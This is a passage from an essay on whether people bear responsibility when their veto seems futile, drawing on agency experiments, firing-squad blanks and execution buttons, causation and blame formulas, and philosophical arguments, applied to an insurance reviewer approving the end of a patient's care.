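*Only giving orders?* reports the same lengthening when the orders came from another participant, who was free to decide what to order, rather than from a scientist. Giving orders may weaken the feeling too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes research in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when they acted themselves. If the insurer's manager tells the reviewer to end the visits, perhaps neither of them will feel fully responsible.

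McCauley thinks the findings support the idea that people feel less responsible under orders, but doubts they explain why people obey. The experimenter, a young woman, recruited only women for the 2016 study, and they may have obeyed partly to help her get the result she wanted. Having been shocked themselves may also have made it seem fairer to shock the other person. No one asked participants how responsible they thought the experimenter was, so the experiments can't show that responsibility passed from participants to experimenter.

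Participants who followed an order to give a shock could have spared the other person by refusing, so their weaker sense of agency cannot be explained by refusal being useless. A reviewer under a manager's orders may also feel less agency, even if she knows that refusing would stop the machine.

### The supposed killing of insects

People don't always feel less responsible when they obey. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told people to drop live beetles one at a time into a coffee grinder and switch it on. Unknown to the participants, a hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. The experimenter reminded half of the participants that the decision was theirs and simply instructed the rest.

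In the first experiment, 22 of the 23 people under instruction went through with the destruction, compared with 7 of the 22 whom the experimenter reminded of their choice. In the second, 22 of 31 people under instruction did so, compared with 11 of 30 who were reminded. The second experiment also asked people what share of the destruction was their own doing and how responsible they felt. Those who had gone through with it gave higher answers for live beetles than for coffee beans or dead beetles, and many chose the top of the scale.

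Götz and colleagues see this as evidence against Stanley Milgram's theory that obedient people hand responsibility to the authority. The result is hard to reconcile with a complete handover, but it contradicts the shock experiments less directly than it may seem to, because most people would feel more responsible for what happens to a beetle than to a coffee bean, whoever gave the orders.

The closer comparison is between the people who obeyed an instruction and those who destroyed the beetles after being reminded that they could refuse. These groups did not differ significantly in how much of the destruction they thought was their doing, or in how responsible they felt. But the comparison involves only 22 people and 11, and an experimenter asked even the second group to do it, whereas in the shock experiments the experimenter looked away while people chose freely. The experimenter also planned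 to tell anyone who objected, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible", but most people under instruction never heard this because they didn't object.

The stakes may also matter. Participants in the shock experiment pressed a button many times to cause brief pain, whereas these participants thought they were killing an animal. A reviewer may feel fully responsible for signing one memorable file about an open wound, but much less responsible for signing the fortieth routine file that afternoon.

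### From a key press to a patient's file

The ratings show that people can feel less in control because somebody else might have acted, even when they know their own action worked. A reviewer who says she has little control may therefore have a veto that always works. But the effect is modest. In the games with a co-player, it was about 4% to 10% of the scale, and most people still felt largely in control. Kirchkamp and Strobel found a somewhat larger drop in felt responsibility.

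The timing method is harder to apply to an approver. Limerick and colleagues note that researchers usually use it for gaps of less than a second and that it may not suit much longer ones, but the reviewer reads a file for twenty minutes and the visits end days later. Beyer and colleagues' explanation for the lower ratings may not apply either, because the difficulty in their game was choosing when to press while guessing when somebody else would. A reviewer who has until Friday can think about her colleagues first and the wound afterward.

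The games also provide little evidence that feeling less in control makes people object less. Participants in the balloon game stopped the balloon less often when they had a co-player, but this was partly because he sometimes stopped it first. Letting him stop it was also a sensible way to save points. The weaker brain response to results may be more relevant. If people pay less attention to results when others could have acted, a reviewer may be slower to notice that her refusals have begun to work.

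None of the games with a co-player let that player undo the participant's press, whereas a reviewer with a futile veto expects her refusal to be undone. An experiment by Moore and Haggard, described by Limerick and colleagues, comes closer, although it had no second player. A key press produced a tone either often or seldom. When presses usually worked, people showed temporal binding even if no tone followed. When presses seldom worked, they showed it only if they heard the tone. If this carries over to approvers, a reviewer whose refusals usually hold could have one overridden and still feel in control, while one who expects to fail would feel in control only when she saw a refusal succeed.

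Pagliari and colleagues report that people in a flight simulator felt less responsible for avoiding a collision the more the autopilot did. But felt control can also rise when a person's influence falls. In a game where players steered a dot that responded after a delay, they felt more in control when a computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. The computer reduced their influence, but the dot went where they wanted. The insurer's reviewer might likewise feel in control of software that ignores her refusals, as long as she seldom disagrees with it.

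## Firing squads and execution buttons

Some execution procedures deliberately weaken or hide the link between one person's act and a death. When the US military shot a prisoner in 1945, one of the twelve soldiers in the firing squad had a blank in his rifle. According to ABC News' *The Army's plans for Fort Hood shooter Nidal Hasan's firing squad execution* (2026), this let each soldier reasonably believe he had not fired the fatal shot. In Japan, several prison officers press buttons at the same time, and only one button opens the trapdoor under the prisoner. Reports differ on whether there are three buttons or five.

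Both procedures let a participant hope that his own act did nothing. But an officer who refused to press his button would have a fair chance of preventing the death, while a soldier who refused to fire would have almost none.

### What the blank changes

A soldier in the 1945 squad had two reasons to think his shot made no difference. He might have had the blank, though the chance of that was only one in twelve. And the other soldiers would have killed the prisoner even if this soldier had refused to fire.

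Suppose each live shot has a 90% chance of killing the prisoner, independently of the others. If one soldier holds his fire, at least ten live rounds remain, and the chance that ten live rounds all fail to kill is one in ten billion. His Δ, the difference his firing makes to the chance of death, is even smaller than that. It would also be tiny if nobody had a blank.

In a small squad, replacing a live round with a blank makes each shooter less likely to fire a bullet but more likely to be able to prevent the death by refusing. With three shooters and three live rounds, if one shooter refuses, there is a 1% chance that both remaining bullets fail, so Δ is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If one rifle holds a blank and the shooters don't know which, a shooter who refuses has a two-in-three chance of holding a live round, in which case only one other bullet remains. Δ rises to 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.06.

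The US Army used far more blanks on December 5, 2026, when it shot Nidal Hasan, a former Army psychiatrist who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) lists four squad members with live rounds, nine with blanks and an officer in charge, all volunteers. The Army did not say why it used blanks or whether the soldiers knew who had them. If they didn't know, each of the thirteen could correctly think that they had probably fired a blank. If they did know, the blanks could not have made the four with live rounds doubt that they had fired bullets, and would only have made it harder for witnesses to tell who had killed Hasan.

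An experienced soldier might also be able to tell from the recoil whether his round was a blank, because a blank has no bullet and so usually kicks less than a live round. If the men in the 1945 squad noticed the difference, the one with the blank would have been reassured, but the other eleven would have known they had fired bullets.

### One live button among several

If only one of the buttons used in a Japanese execution opens the trapdoor, the death has a single cause and is not overdetermined, though nobody in the room can tell which officer caused it. An officer who refuses has a one in three chance of having the live button if there are three buttons, or one in five if there are five, so Δ is 0.33 or 0.2.

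An officer who thought the hanging was wrong would have nearly as much reason to refuse as if he were alone. Using the insurer's reviewer's numbers, a harm of 10,000 and a cost of 50, refusing would be worth about 3,300 with three buttons and 2,000 with five. Most of the officers would be right to think "It probably wasn't me," but that would be a poor reason to press the button.

The table compares the procedures, again assuming that each live shot kills nine times in ten. It also assumes that nobody replaces a person who refuses and nobody orders a second attempt.

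| Procedure | Chance that one person's act is live | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| US Army, 1945: twelve shooters, one blank | 92% | Under one in ten billion |
| US Army, 2026: thirteen shooters, nine blanks | 31% | 0.0003 |
| Three shooters, no blank | 100% | 0.009 |
| Japan, if five buttons | 20% | 0.2 |
| Japan, if three buttons | 33% | 0.33 |

A member of the three-person squad certainly fires a bullet, but can change very little by refusing. An officer with one of five buttons could change much more by refusing, even though pressing the button probably does nothing.

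The three officers' Δs add up to 1. The twelve soldiers' Δs add up to almost 0, even though the prisoner would live if they all refused, so the squad has a veto that no single soldier has. In practice, a prison could replace an officer who refused, and an army could replace a soldier. Replacement would reduce Δ in every row of the table, separately from any effect of the blank or the hidden wiring.

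### Nevada's shooting machine

In 1911 Nevada gave condemned prisoners a choice between hanging and shooting. Andriza Mircovich, convicted of murder the next year, chose to be shot. The first plan was for five riflemen, one with a blank, but the warden couldn't find five willing men, and several guards resigned. The blank evidently didn't overcome their reluctance, though they may have objected to the execution itself or to other parts of the job.

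The prison instead used a machine to execute Mircovich on May 14, 1913. The Nevada Attorney General's *George B. Thatcher* records that the state never used it again. According to Executed Today, a website on the history of executions, three guards each aimed one of three mounted rifles, only two of which held live ammunition. The guards then cut three strings at the same time, only one of which fired the machine.

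This arrangement gave the same guard two very different chances to prevent the death. If he had secretly aimed his rifle wide, he would probably have changed nothing, because his might have been the blank and the other live rifle would have been enough. (Both bullets hit Mircovich in the heart.) On the assumptions used above, Δ for aiming was about 0.06, so a guard who consoled himself with the thought that the other rifles would have killed Mircovich anyway was roughly right about his aim. He was wrong about his string, because there was a one in three chance that the machine would not have fired if he had refused to cut it.

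### Idaho's search for a remote trigger

A century later, Idaho's prison department also looked for a machine. In September 2025 it was seeking rifles that staff could fire remotely, as it prepared for a law that would make shooting the state's main method of execution. A spokesman said in the Idaho Statesman's *Idaho plans for firing squad executions aim to keep prison staff* that this would allow executions "with minimal involvement from our staff".

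Remote control puts a person further from the prisoner but does not make that person's act matter less. If one operator fired all the rifles with one button, the operator's Δ would be close to 1, about a hundred times that of a shooter in a squad of three. The operator might still find pressing the button easier than holding a rifle, but could not truthfully say that refusing would have been useless.

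Bruce Skaug, the legislator who sponsored the law, worried that the button might not work. As he understood it, a conventional squad would stand ready in case the machinery failed. If the prison also used that squad when an operator refused to press the button, the refusal would not prevent the execution.

The department never obtained a remote system. Fixler's *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions* describes the protocol it adopted in June 2026. Three police volunteers fire together at a target over the prisoner's heart. The team also has two alternates and a leader who loads the rifles. Each rifle holds a single round, and Fixler mentions no blank, so all three shooters would know they had fired a bullet. After waiting up to two minutes for signs of life to stop, the prison director can order another volley. Because two alternates and a second volley are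 available, a shooter who refused would probably delay the death by minutes at most.

Only the director and a deputy may know the shooters' names. Keeping the names from the public could protect shooters from threats or unwanted attention without easing their guilt, since they still know what they did. A blank is meant to give the shooters themselves some doubt about whether they fired a live round.

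Two prisoners on Idaho's death row, Thomas Creech and Gerald Pizzuto, sued over the protocol on July 6, 2026. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that tracks capital punishment, they complain that the director approved it in secret and gave no reasons. They also argue that the protocol does not account for the stress of killing someone and requires no psychological screening of the people who do it. Idaho's legislature had exempted execution procedures from the state's administrative law in March, but the prisoners say the exemption does not cover the director's approval of the protocol or its rules on who may take part.

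Their suit appeared undecided in early December 2026. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about similar claims. Ohio's supreme court held that such rules did not apply to execution protocols, while Kentucky's held that they did. A separate federal injunction was blocking executions in Idaho in September 2025, after three news organisations sued to see more of how staff prepare and give lethal drugs.

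### What happens to the people who carry out executions

Idaho officials justified their choices partly by citing the strain on prison staff. Governor Brad Little wrote in 2023 that the state had to minimise stress on corrections workers, and the department hoped that police would be better prepared to carry out executions. Bryan Lovell, head of the state's main police association, told Fixler that this was a misconception. Police officers train to use deadly force against an immediate danger and to avoid it if they can, which he called the opposite of a planned execution. He did not think they would cope with the trauma better than prison officers.

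The best-known study of execution staff, *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005), compared three groups of prison staff in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comfort prisoners and victims' families, and guards who take no part. It measured eight kinds of *moral disengagement*, the ways people avoid the self-reproach that would otherwise stop them from doing something. The execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications for executions and on denying personal responsibility.

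Staff rated their agreement with 19 statements. The Argentine newspaper La Nación printed some of them, including that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes and that executions today minimise suffering. An executioner could agree with both and still believe that he personally caused the death. Someone who thinks an execution is right has no wish to refuse, so it hardly matters to him whether refusing would work. Disavowing responsibility is closer to believing that refusal is futile, but it could also mean "I was following a court's order".

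The study can't show that carrying out executions changed anybody's views. People who already support the death penalty may be more willing to join an execution team, and guards who felt too responsible may have left. Either of these would lead to higher scores among executioners even if the work had no effect on them.

High scores don't measure distress either. A person might score highly because these justifications prevent distress, or because they are distressed and need the justifications. The Death Penalty Information Center says that executions harm the mental health of prison staff. This is plausible, but even solid evidence of harm would not show that a blank round reduces it.

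La Nación also reports a remark that execution staff never discuss that part of their work, even with their families or each other. If so, a member with doubts is unlikely to learn whether the others share them, and may underestimate the others' scruples, as the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study did.

### Does the blank help?

People who describe firing squads often say that the blank eases the shooters' consciences. The Associated Press story that ABC News published gives this as the blank's purpose, but that isn't evidence that it works. Kirchkamp and Strobel's results make some relief plausible, but their participants were only dividing a few euros, and people in the beetle experiment felt highly responsible even when following instructions.

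The blank could also make things worse for some shooters. A shooter who knows he fired a bullet may eventually come to terms with it, while one who is unsure may keep going over the recoil and the sound. It would take evidence from shooters to show which reaction is more common, and the answer may differ between the first weeks after an execution and the years that follow.

A direct test would compare shooters who might have had a blank with shooters who knew they had live rounds, and follow both groups for years. It would need many more shooters than recent executions provide. South Carolina shot three prisoners in 2025, and witnesses to the first two executions described three riflemen at each. The number of shooters may grow, since the Justice Department added the firing squad to the federal protocol in April 2026. But shooters in different places would differ in training, secrecy and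 the support they got afterward.

A laboratory experiment could at least separate the blank's two features. Three people would each press a button to cancel a charity donation in return for €1. In one version, only one button would work, and nobody would know which. In the other, all three would work, and any one press would cancel the donation. Each person's Δ would be a third in the first version and, if the others pressed, zero in the second. If people felt equally relieved in both, hiding the cause would relieve them as much as making their refusal useless. Researchers could then test whether people in the first version also refused less often, even though their veto might work.

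### Sparing the shooter or hiding the state

There is a good case for sparing executioners distress. They did not pass the sentence, and if the execution will happen anyway, their suffering helps nobody. A blank round also doesn't necessarily hide who made the decision. In Hasan's case, the Army named President Trump as the person who approved the sentence and the acting Army secretary as the person who set the time, place and manner. The military could not have carried out the sentence without Trump's approval.

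Critics object that secrecy about the final act makes it easier for a state to kill without anyone answering for how it was done. Two days before Hasan's death, Austin Sarat, a scholar of the death penalty, told the Associated Press that the government had first planned to livestream the execution but then would not say who would carry it out, or how. The Army published the make-up of the squad only after the execution.

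The people who decide on an execution can also feel less responsible for it. Some jurors who vote for death expect appeal judges to make the final decision, or expect the prisoner to grow old in prison. If the judges then defer to the jury, and the shooters to the judges, each may think that somebody else decided. A blank adds to this existing problem by adding one more person who can think so.

Making executions easier for the people who carry them out also hides some of their objections. When Nevada's guards resigned, the warden learned how strongly they objected. A procedure that made them comfortable enough to stay would have concealed this, and the state might have mistaken their participation for support.

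The feeling that one's act may have had no effect matters more for an approver than for a shooter. Nobody asks the members of a firing squad to judge whether the prisoner should die, so their discomfort arguably does little good. The insurer's reviewer has her job because she might notice a bad decision and refuse it. A procedure that makes her feel her signature probably did nothing weakens that safeguard.

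Her closest counterpart in the Hasan case was a judge. Slayton (2026), in *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad*, reports that a federal district judge halted the execution for a review, an appeals court overturned that decision, and the Supreme Court let the execution proceed. The judge's veto failed, but other courts had to overrule it, and everyone could see which courts did.

### Blanks and hidden buttons in an approval system

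An insurer could reproduce these procedures without intending to spare anyone's conscience. Suppose it checks its reviewers' work by making one file in ten an old, settled case. These test files act as blanks, because a reviewer uneasy about a patient's open wound can tell herself that his file may be a test. If her refusals are final in real cases, Δ is still 0.9, and refusing is worth 9,000. The test files barely change what her veto can do, but they give her a new reason to think that signing might be harmless.

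The insurer could create a hidden button through a research project comparing its reviewers. It might send each file to three of them and act on one answer, which the software picks at random. No reviewer would know whose answer counted, and the log might record only that "clinical review" had approved. Each reviewer would have a Δ of a third, so refusing would be worth about 3,300, compared with 100 in the office where any one of three approvals was enough.

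The reviewer might not be able to tell these offices apart, because in both, three people answer, she often refuses, and patients often lose their nurses anyway. Counting how often care ends after she refuses would help, but only if she learned the outcome of enough cases. If her colleagues each sign 90% of files, care would end after 60% of her refusals in the office that picks one answer at random, and after 99% in the office where one approval is enough. Care would end after five refusals in a row about 8% of the time in the first office and 95% of the time in the second. The three failures in a row that discouraged her would happen about a fifth of the time even in the first office, where her answer had a one in three chance of deciding each case.

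## Blame when the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose the patient loses his nurse, his wound becomes infected, and he ends up in hospital. His family wants to know who is to blame. The reviewer says that his visits would have ended whether or not she signed. Spelled out, her excuse is an argument:

1. The harm would have happened whatever I did.
2. I am responsible only for what my choice changes.
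3. So I am not responsible for the harm.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who still holds her responsible has to reject one of the premises.

### Would the visits really have ended?

The first premise is that Δ is zero, but people often assert it when they know only that Δ is small. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) rejected the view that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, though he granted that it was plausible. He did not find it plausible that a very tiny chance is no chance. A reviewer with a 1% chance of saving the visits can say only that the chance wasn't worth the trouble, which is a different excuse from having had no chance.

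The premise also depends on how the reviewer describes the harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example in which six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it will probably save one of them, but the other five will die either way. Someone who leaves the lever alone is not to blame for the five deaths but is partly to blame for the sixth. Likewise, if a refusal would have kept the nurse coming for two more days, the reviewer may have an excuse for the end of the visits but not for the loss of those two days.

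She might also be wrong about Δ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge people by what they should have believed, so they would not excuse a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely, or a doctor who thought a drug was safe because he hadn't read the warnings. The reviewer's pessimism rests on three patients, two of whom may have moved to a clinic. If she could have learned from one phone call that her refusals usually hold, her honest belief that they don't is a poor excuse.

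Even if refusing was useless on the day she signed, she may have had a better chance earlier. After the third failure she could have asked the payments office what was happening, and the fourth refusal might then have worked. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that people who deploy AI agents are answerable for what the agents do, even without fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They can't check every action, but they can set rules before the agent starts. At the insurer, this applies more to the managers who designed the process than to the reviewer, who may have had no say in it.

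### When two causes are each enough

Now suppose she is right, and nothing she could have done would have saved the visits. The second premise still needs a defence, and the usual one is the *but-for test*, which counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act.

This test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each sufficient. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match, so the match fails the test. The lightning fails for the same reason, which leaves the fire without a cause. Similarly, if two reviewers sign the same file on the same morning, each could point to the other's signature, and it would seem that neither ended the patient's care.

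Legal scholars developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for such cases. Hart and Honoré first described the idea, and Wright worked it out in detail. As Halpern states it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event.

In the reviewer's case, the set contains her signature and the insurer's rule that one signature ends the visits. The two together are enough to end the visits and the rule alone is not, so her signature is a cause. Her colleague's signature is a cause for the same reason. The test works because we can leave her colleague's signature out of the set, whereas under the but-for test we keep it and ask what would have happened without hers.

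The reviewer has even less of an excuse if a colleague would have signed the next day had the reviewer refused. The colleague never signed, so the only signature was the reviewer's, and it ended the visits.

The NESS test has difficulty with cases where one cause produces the harm before another can. In an example Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. David killed her, yet the poison and the drinking seem to be enough for her death, which would make Claire a cause as well. Wright answers that the poison causes the death only if Pamela is alive when it takes effect. Halpern thinks this identifies the right cause but doesn't fix the test, because the test doesn't define what makes a set "sufficient".

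Timing matters in the insurer's case too. Suppose the payment authorisation is due to lapse on Wednesday, and the nursing agency will then stop sending anyone. If the reviewer signs on Thursday, she is like Claire, because the visits have already ended for another reason. If she signs on Tuesday and the nurse stops coming that afternoon, she is like David, and she can't defend herself by pointing out that the authorisation would have lapsed the next day.

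### Degrees of responsibility

Both tests treat causation as all or nothing. But a voter in an 11–0 landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a simple formula:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the person's choice. In the 6–5 vote, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one more switch mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

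If the reviewer's veto binds, k is 0 and her degree of responsibility for ending the visits is 1. If one bypass works, such as a colleague who has also signed, that would have to change before her answer mattered, so k is 1 and her degree is one half. The table applies the formula to the office with three reviewers, assuming all three signed. The last column repeats the Δ she faced beforehand, when each colleague had a 90% chance of approving.

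| Rule | Colleagues who would have had to refuse (k) | Degree of responsibility | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one approval ends the visits | 2 | 1/3 | 0.01 |
| Two approvals end the visits | 1 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| All three must approve | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

Her responsibility falls much more slowly than Δ. Δ depends on how likely her colleagues were to refuse, while k is only the number who would have had to refuse. She could therefore be right that refusing had almost no chance of helping, and her degree of responsibility could still be one third. These degrees don't add up to a fixed total, since six people each have a degree of 1 in the 6–5 vote.

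When a colleague is standing by to act, the figure of one half depends on how we model the case. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. To find Suzy's degree of responsibility, we imagine that she hadn't thrown. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without any other change, so her degree is 1. But Billy has perfect aim, so it is odd to imagine him throwing and missing. If we rule that out, we also have to imagine that he didn't throw, and this one extra change lowers her degree to 1/2.

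The formula doesn't determine which value is right. The reviewer would argue for one half because her colleague was ready to sign, while the patient's family would argue for 1 because the colleague never signed.

Halpern calls counting changes "admittedly a naive definition". He mentions an alternative, 1/2ᵏ, which would give a reviewer with two bypasses a quarter instead of a third. Some evidence suggests that the original formula matches how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did. Halpern notes later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways a choice could have become pivotal.

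### Allowing for what she believed

The formula takes the facts as known, but the reviewer signed without knowing whether a bypass existed. For such cases Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one. If she was 80% sure of one working bypass and otherwise expected her veto to bind, her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. In the office that acts on one of three answers at random, one reviewer turns out to have a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/3. (Chockler and Halpern's own example is a firing squad with one live round.)

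Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is much kinder to the excuse. It starts with the difference the person believed her choice would make and reduces it if acting better would have been costly:

blameworthiness = Δ × (N − extra cost of refusing)/N

N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters. The formula includes the cost because we don't usually blame somebody for failing to give up his life to save another person. Refusing has a cost of 50 for the reviewer, so if N is 1,000, her blameworthiness is 0.95 when her veto binds. When she is 80% sure of a bypass, Δ is 0.2 and her blameworthiness is 0.19, less than a third of the 0.6 above. If she reasonably believes that Δ is zero, her blameworthiness is zero too.

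This formalizes the second premise of her argument, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out a troubling result. Suppose each member of a fishing fleet has good reason to expect the others to overfish. Each then has low blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks, because his own restraint would not have prevented it. But the fleet as a whole could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness as a single agent is close to 1.

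In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first determine how much blame a group deserves for what its members could have prevented by coordinating. They then divide that blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could assemble. If three reviewers each signed because the other two would have signed anyway, they would get equal shares of the blame. That seems fair if they sit in the same room and could have agreed to refuse, but it is harsher on reviewers who work from home and never learn who else has the file.

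### What philosophers have said about the excuse

Glover (1975) wrote the classic essay on "it makes no difference whether or not I do it". He thought most people would not take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find it hard to rebut. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes on the essay, gives the example of taking a job at a chemical weapons lab that somebody else will take if you turn it down.

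Glover's best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), concerns harms too small to notice. One week, a group of bandits each eat a villager's plateful of beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The plates end up just as empty, but each bandit claims he has harmed nobody, since no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover replies that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for his fraction of it, however small.

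Assigning each person a fraction of the harm would stop thirty reviewers from each cutting a minute off a patient's half-hour visits and denying that they had done anything. But it doesn't help when a reviewer's signature either ends the visits or adds nothing to what a colleague has already done, because there is no fraction of the harm to assign to her.

Parfit proposed a more direct answer in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. On this view, the two reviewers who signed on the same morning together ended the patient's care, so neither can excuse herself by pointing to the other's signature.

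This view is attractive because it accounts for how each reviewer gives the other an excuse. When one approval is enough, a reviewer's readiness to sign makes her colleague's veto futile, because she is the "someone else" who will approve if the colleague doesn't.

In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, Parfit wrote of his earlier claim, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He had come to think one never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. His change of mind doesn't refute the earlier view, but that view also has trouble with the case of the colleague in reserve. She hasn't signed anything, so there is no second act to include in the set. One could include her willingness to sign, but then the reviewer would be guilty partly because of what somebody else was prepared to do.

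The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's earlier view and argues that what matters in such cases is what people intend. On this view, a reviewer who signs to avoid an awkward talk with her manager may be acting wrongly, while one who signs to keep a job in which she can protect other patients may not be. Many people would judge the two this way, but critics can ask why signing the same file should be permissible for one reviewer and not the other. The reviewers' motives may affect how we should judge them as people without affecting whether either should have signed.

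In 1969, Harry Frankfurt attacked a different assumption, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined someone secretly watching a man named Jones. If Jones were about to decide against a certain act, the watcher would make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so the watcher never interferes. Jones had no alternative, but he seems fully responsible because the watcher played no part in what happened.

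In an insurer's version of this case, software would change any refusal into an approval. The reviewer doesn't know this and approves, so the software changes nothing. When she later finds out about it, she can't use it as an excuse. Critics of Frankfurt reply that Jones had an alternative, because he could at least have started to decide differently. The reviewer had a much larger one, since she could have pressed "refuse".

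Frankfurt's argument is also about responsibility for an act, while her excuse is about an outcome. Someone could agree that she is responsible for approving but deny that she is responsible for the loss of the visits. She would still have to answer for falsely certifying that a patient with an open wound no longer needed a nurse, because she alone decided whether that statement appeared under her name.

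A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, may accept the excuse. On this view, signing was not wrong if Δ is zero and refusing does no other good. The position is most persuasive when refusing makes things worse. The Pomona notes mention Bernard Williams's example of a captain who will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim shoots one of them. The villager Jim would shoot dies either way, and nineteen others die if Jim refuses.

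But the excuse is a problem for consequentialists too. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which things go badly if enough people act in a certain way, although no one person's act seems to make a difference. If everybody may act that way, consequentialism appears to permit a result that it condemns. The consequentialist's best reply is that each person usually has a small chance of making the difference, which is Parfit's point about tiny chances again.

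When refusing had no chance of preventing the harm, a consequentialist may still have a reason to blame the reviewer, because blame can affect what other reviewers do. If auditors and families accept "it would have happened anyway" from everyone, more reviewers will sign, and each signature will make the next reviewer's excuse more accurate. Blame might keep some of them refusing. The reviewer could fairly complain that this makes an example of her for something the consequentialist doesn't think was wrong.

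The excuse seems to reduce her responsibility for the lost visits without removing it. The but-for test doesn't adequately support the claim that she is responsible only for what she changes, and the claim has the odd result that a group can do serious harm for which nobody is to blame. But it would be just as odd to blame her as much as a reviewer who could have saved the visits and chose not to.

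### How people punish a vote that changed nothing

People who suffer from a group's decision seem to take a similar middle position. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), three people voted in turn on how to divide 30 points among themselves and three others who had no vote. The majority chose between an equal split of 5 points each and an unequal split that gave each voter 9 and each of the others 1. One of the people without a vote could then give up one point to take up to seven points away from the voters. Each of the 72 people in that role stated beforehand how they would punish every possible sequence of votes. The table shows the average punishment when the unequal split won.

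| What the voter did | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Cast the deciding vote for the unequal split | 2.12 |
| Voted for it earlier, while the result was still open | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the other two had settled the result | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

The voters in the third row most closely resemble an approver with a futile veto. They knew their vote would change nothing and lost about 40% as many points as those who cast the deciding vote. Last voters lost about as much, 0.92 points, when they backed the unequal split after the equal one had already won. Since their vote had no effect, people were evidently punishing them for the choice itself. These voters stood to gain from the unequal split, though, so voting for it looked greedy. A reviewer who signs reluctantly might get more sympathy.

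It is less certain that people punish the deciding voter more than others who voted selfishly. The difference was clear only when the deciding voter voted last. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, could not reproduce the difference and found that punishment depended on how unkind a choice was. Even in the original data, whether a voter tried to bring about the unequal split explained about a quarter of the variation in punishment, while casting the deciding vote explained about an eighth.

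Some voters nevertheless tried to avoid deciding. Forty-three people always chose the unequal split when they voted last and the others had disagreed. But when they voted second and the first vote was for the unequal split, nine of them voted for the equal one, probably hoping that the last voter would take the blame. Second voters who passed up the deciding vote could expect 7.75 points on average, compared with 7.10 for those who cast it. Similarly, a reviewer who wants a file closed could refuse to sign it, knowing that a colleague will, and an auditor would then mistake her for one of the conscientious reviewers.

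### Whether a machine takes some of the blame

Two groups of researchers have tested whether people blame someone less for a bad result when a machine was involved, and their results conflict.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people solve picture puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

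Most people were generous even after failures. When the bonus was lost, those who had relied on an algorithm received 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for those who had done the work themselves. Delegating to a person made no clear difference (8.26 against 7.29). Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

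However, the paper reports no direct comparison of the two kinds of delegate. The algorithm's advantage was about 3.5 units larger than the human delegate's, and the published test results imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. People also didn't seem to be looking for a scapegoat, since the difference between the 56% who delegated to the algorithm and the 46% who delegated to a person could easily be due to chance.

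The delegators never saw the answer that cost somebody a bonus, whereas the reviewer read the nurse's notes and signed anyway. This difference between delegating and approving probably matters here.

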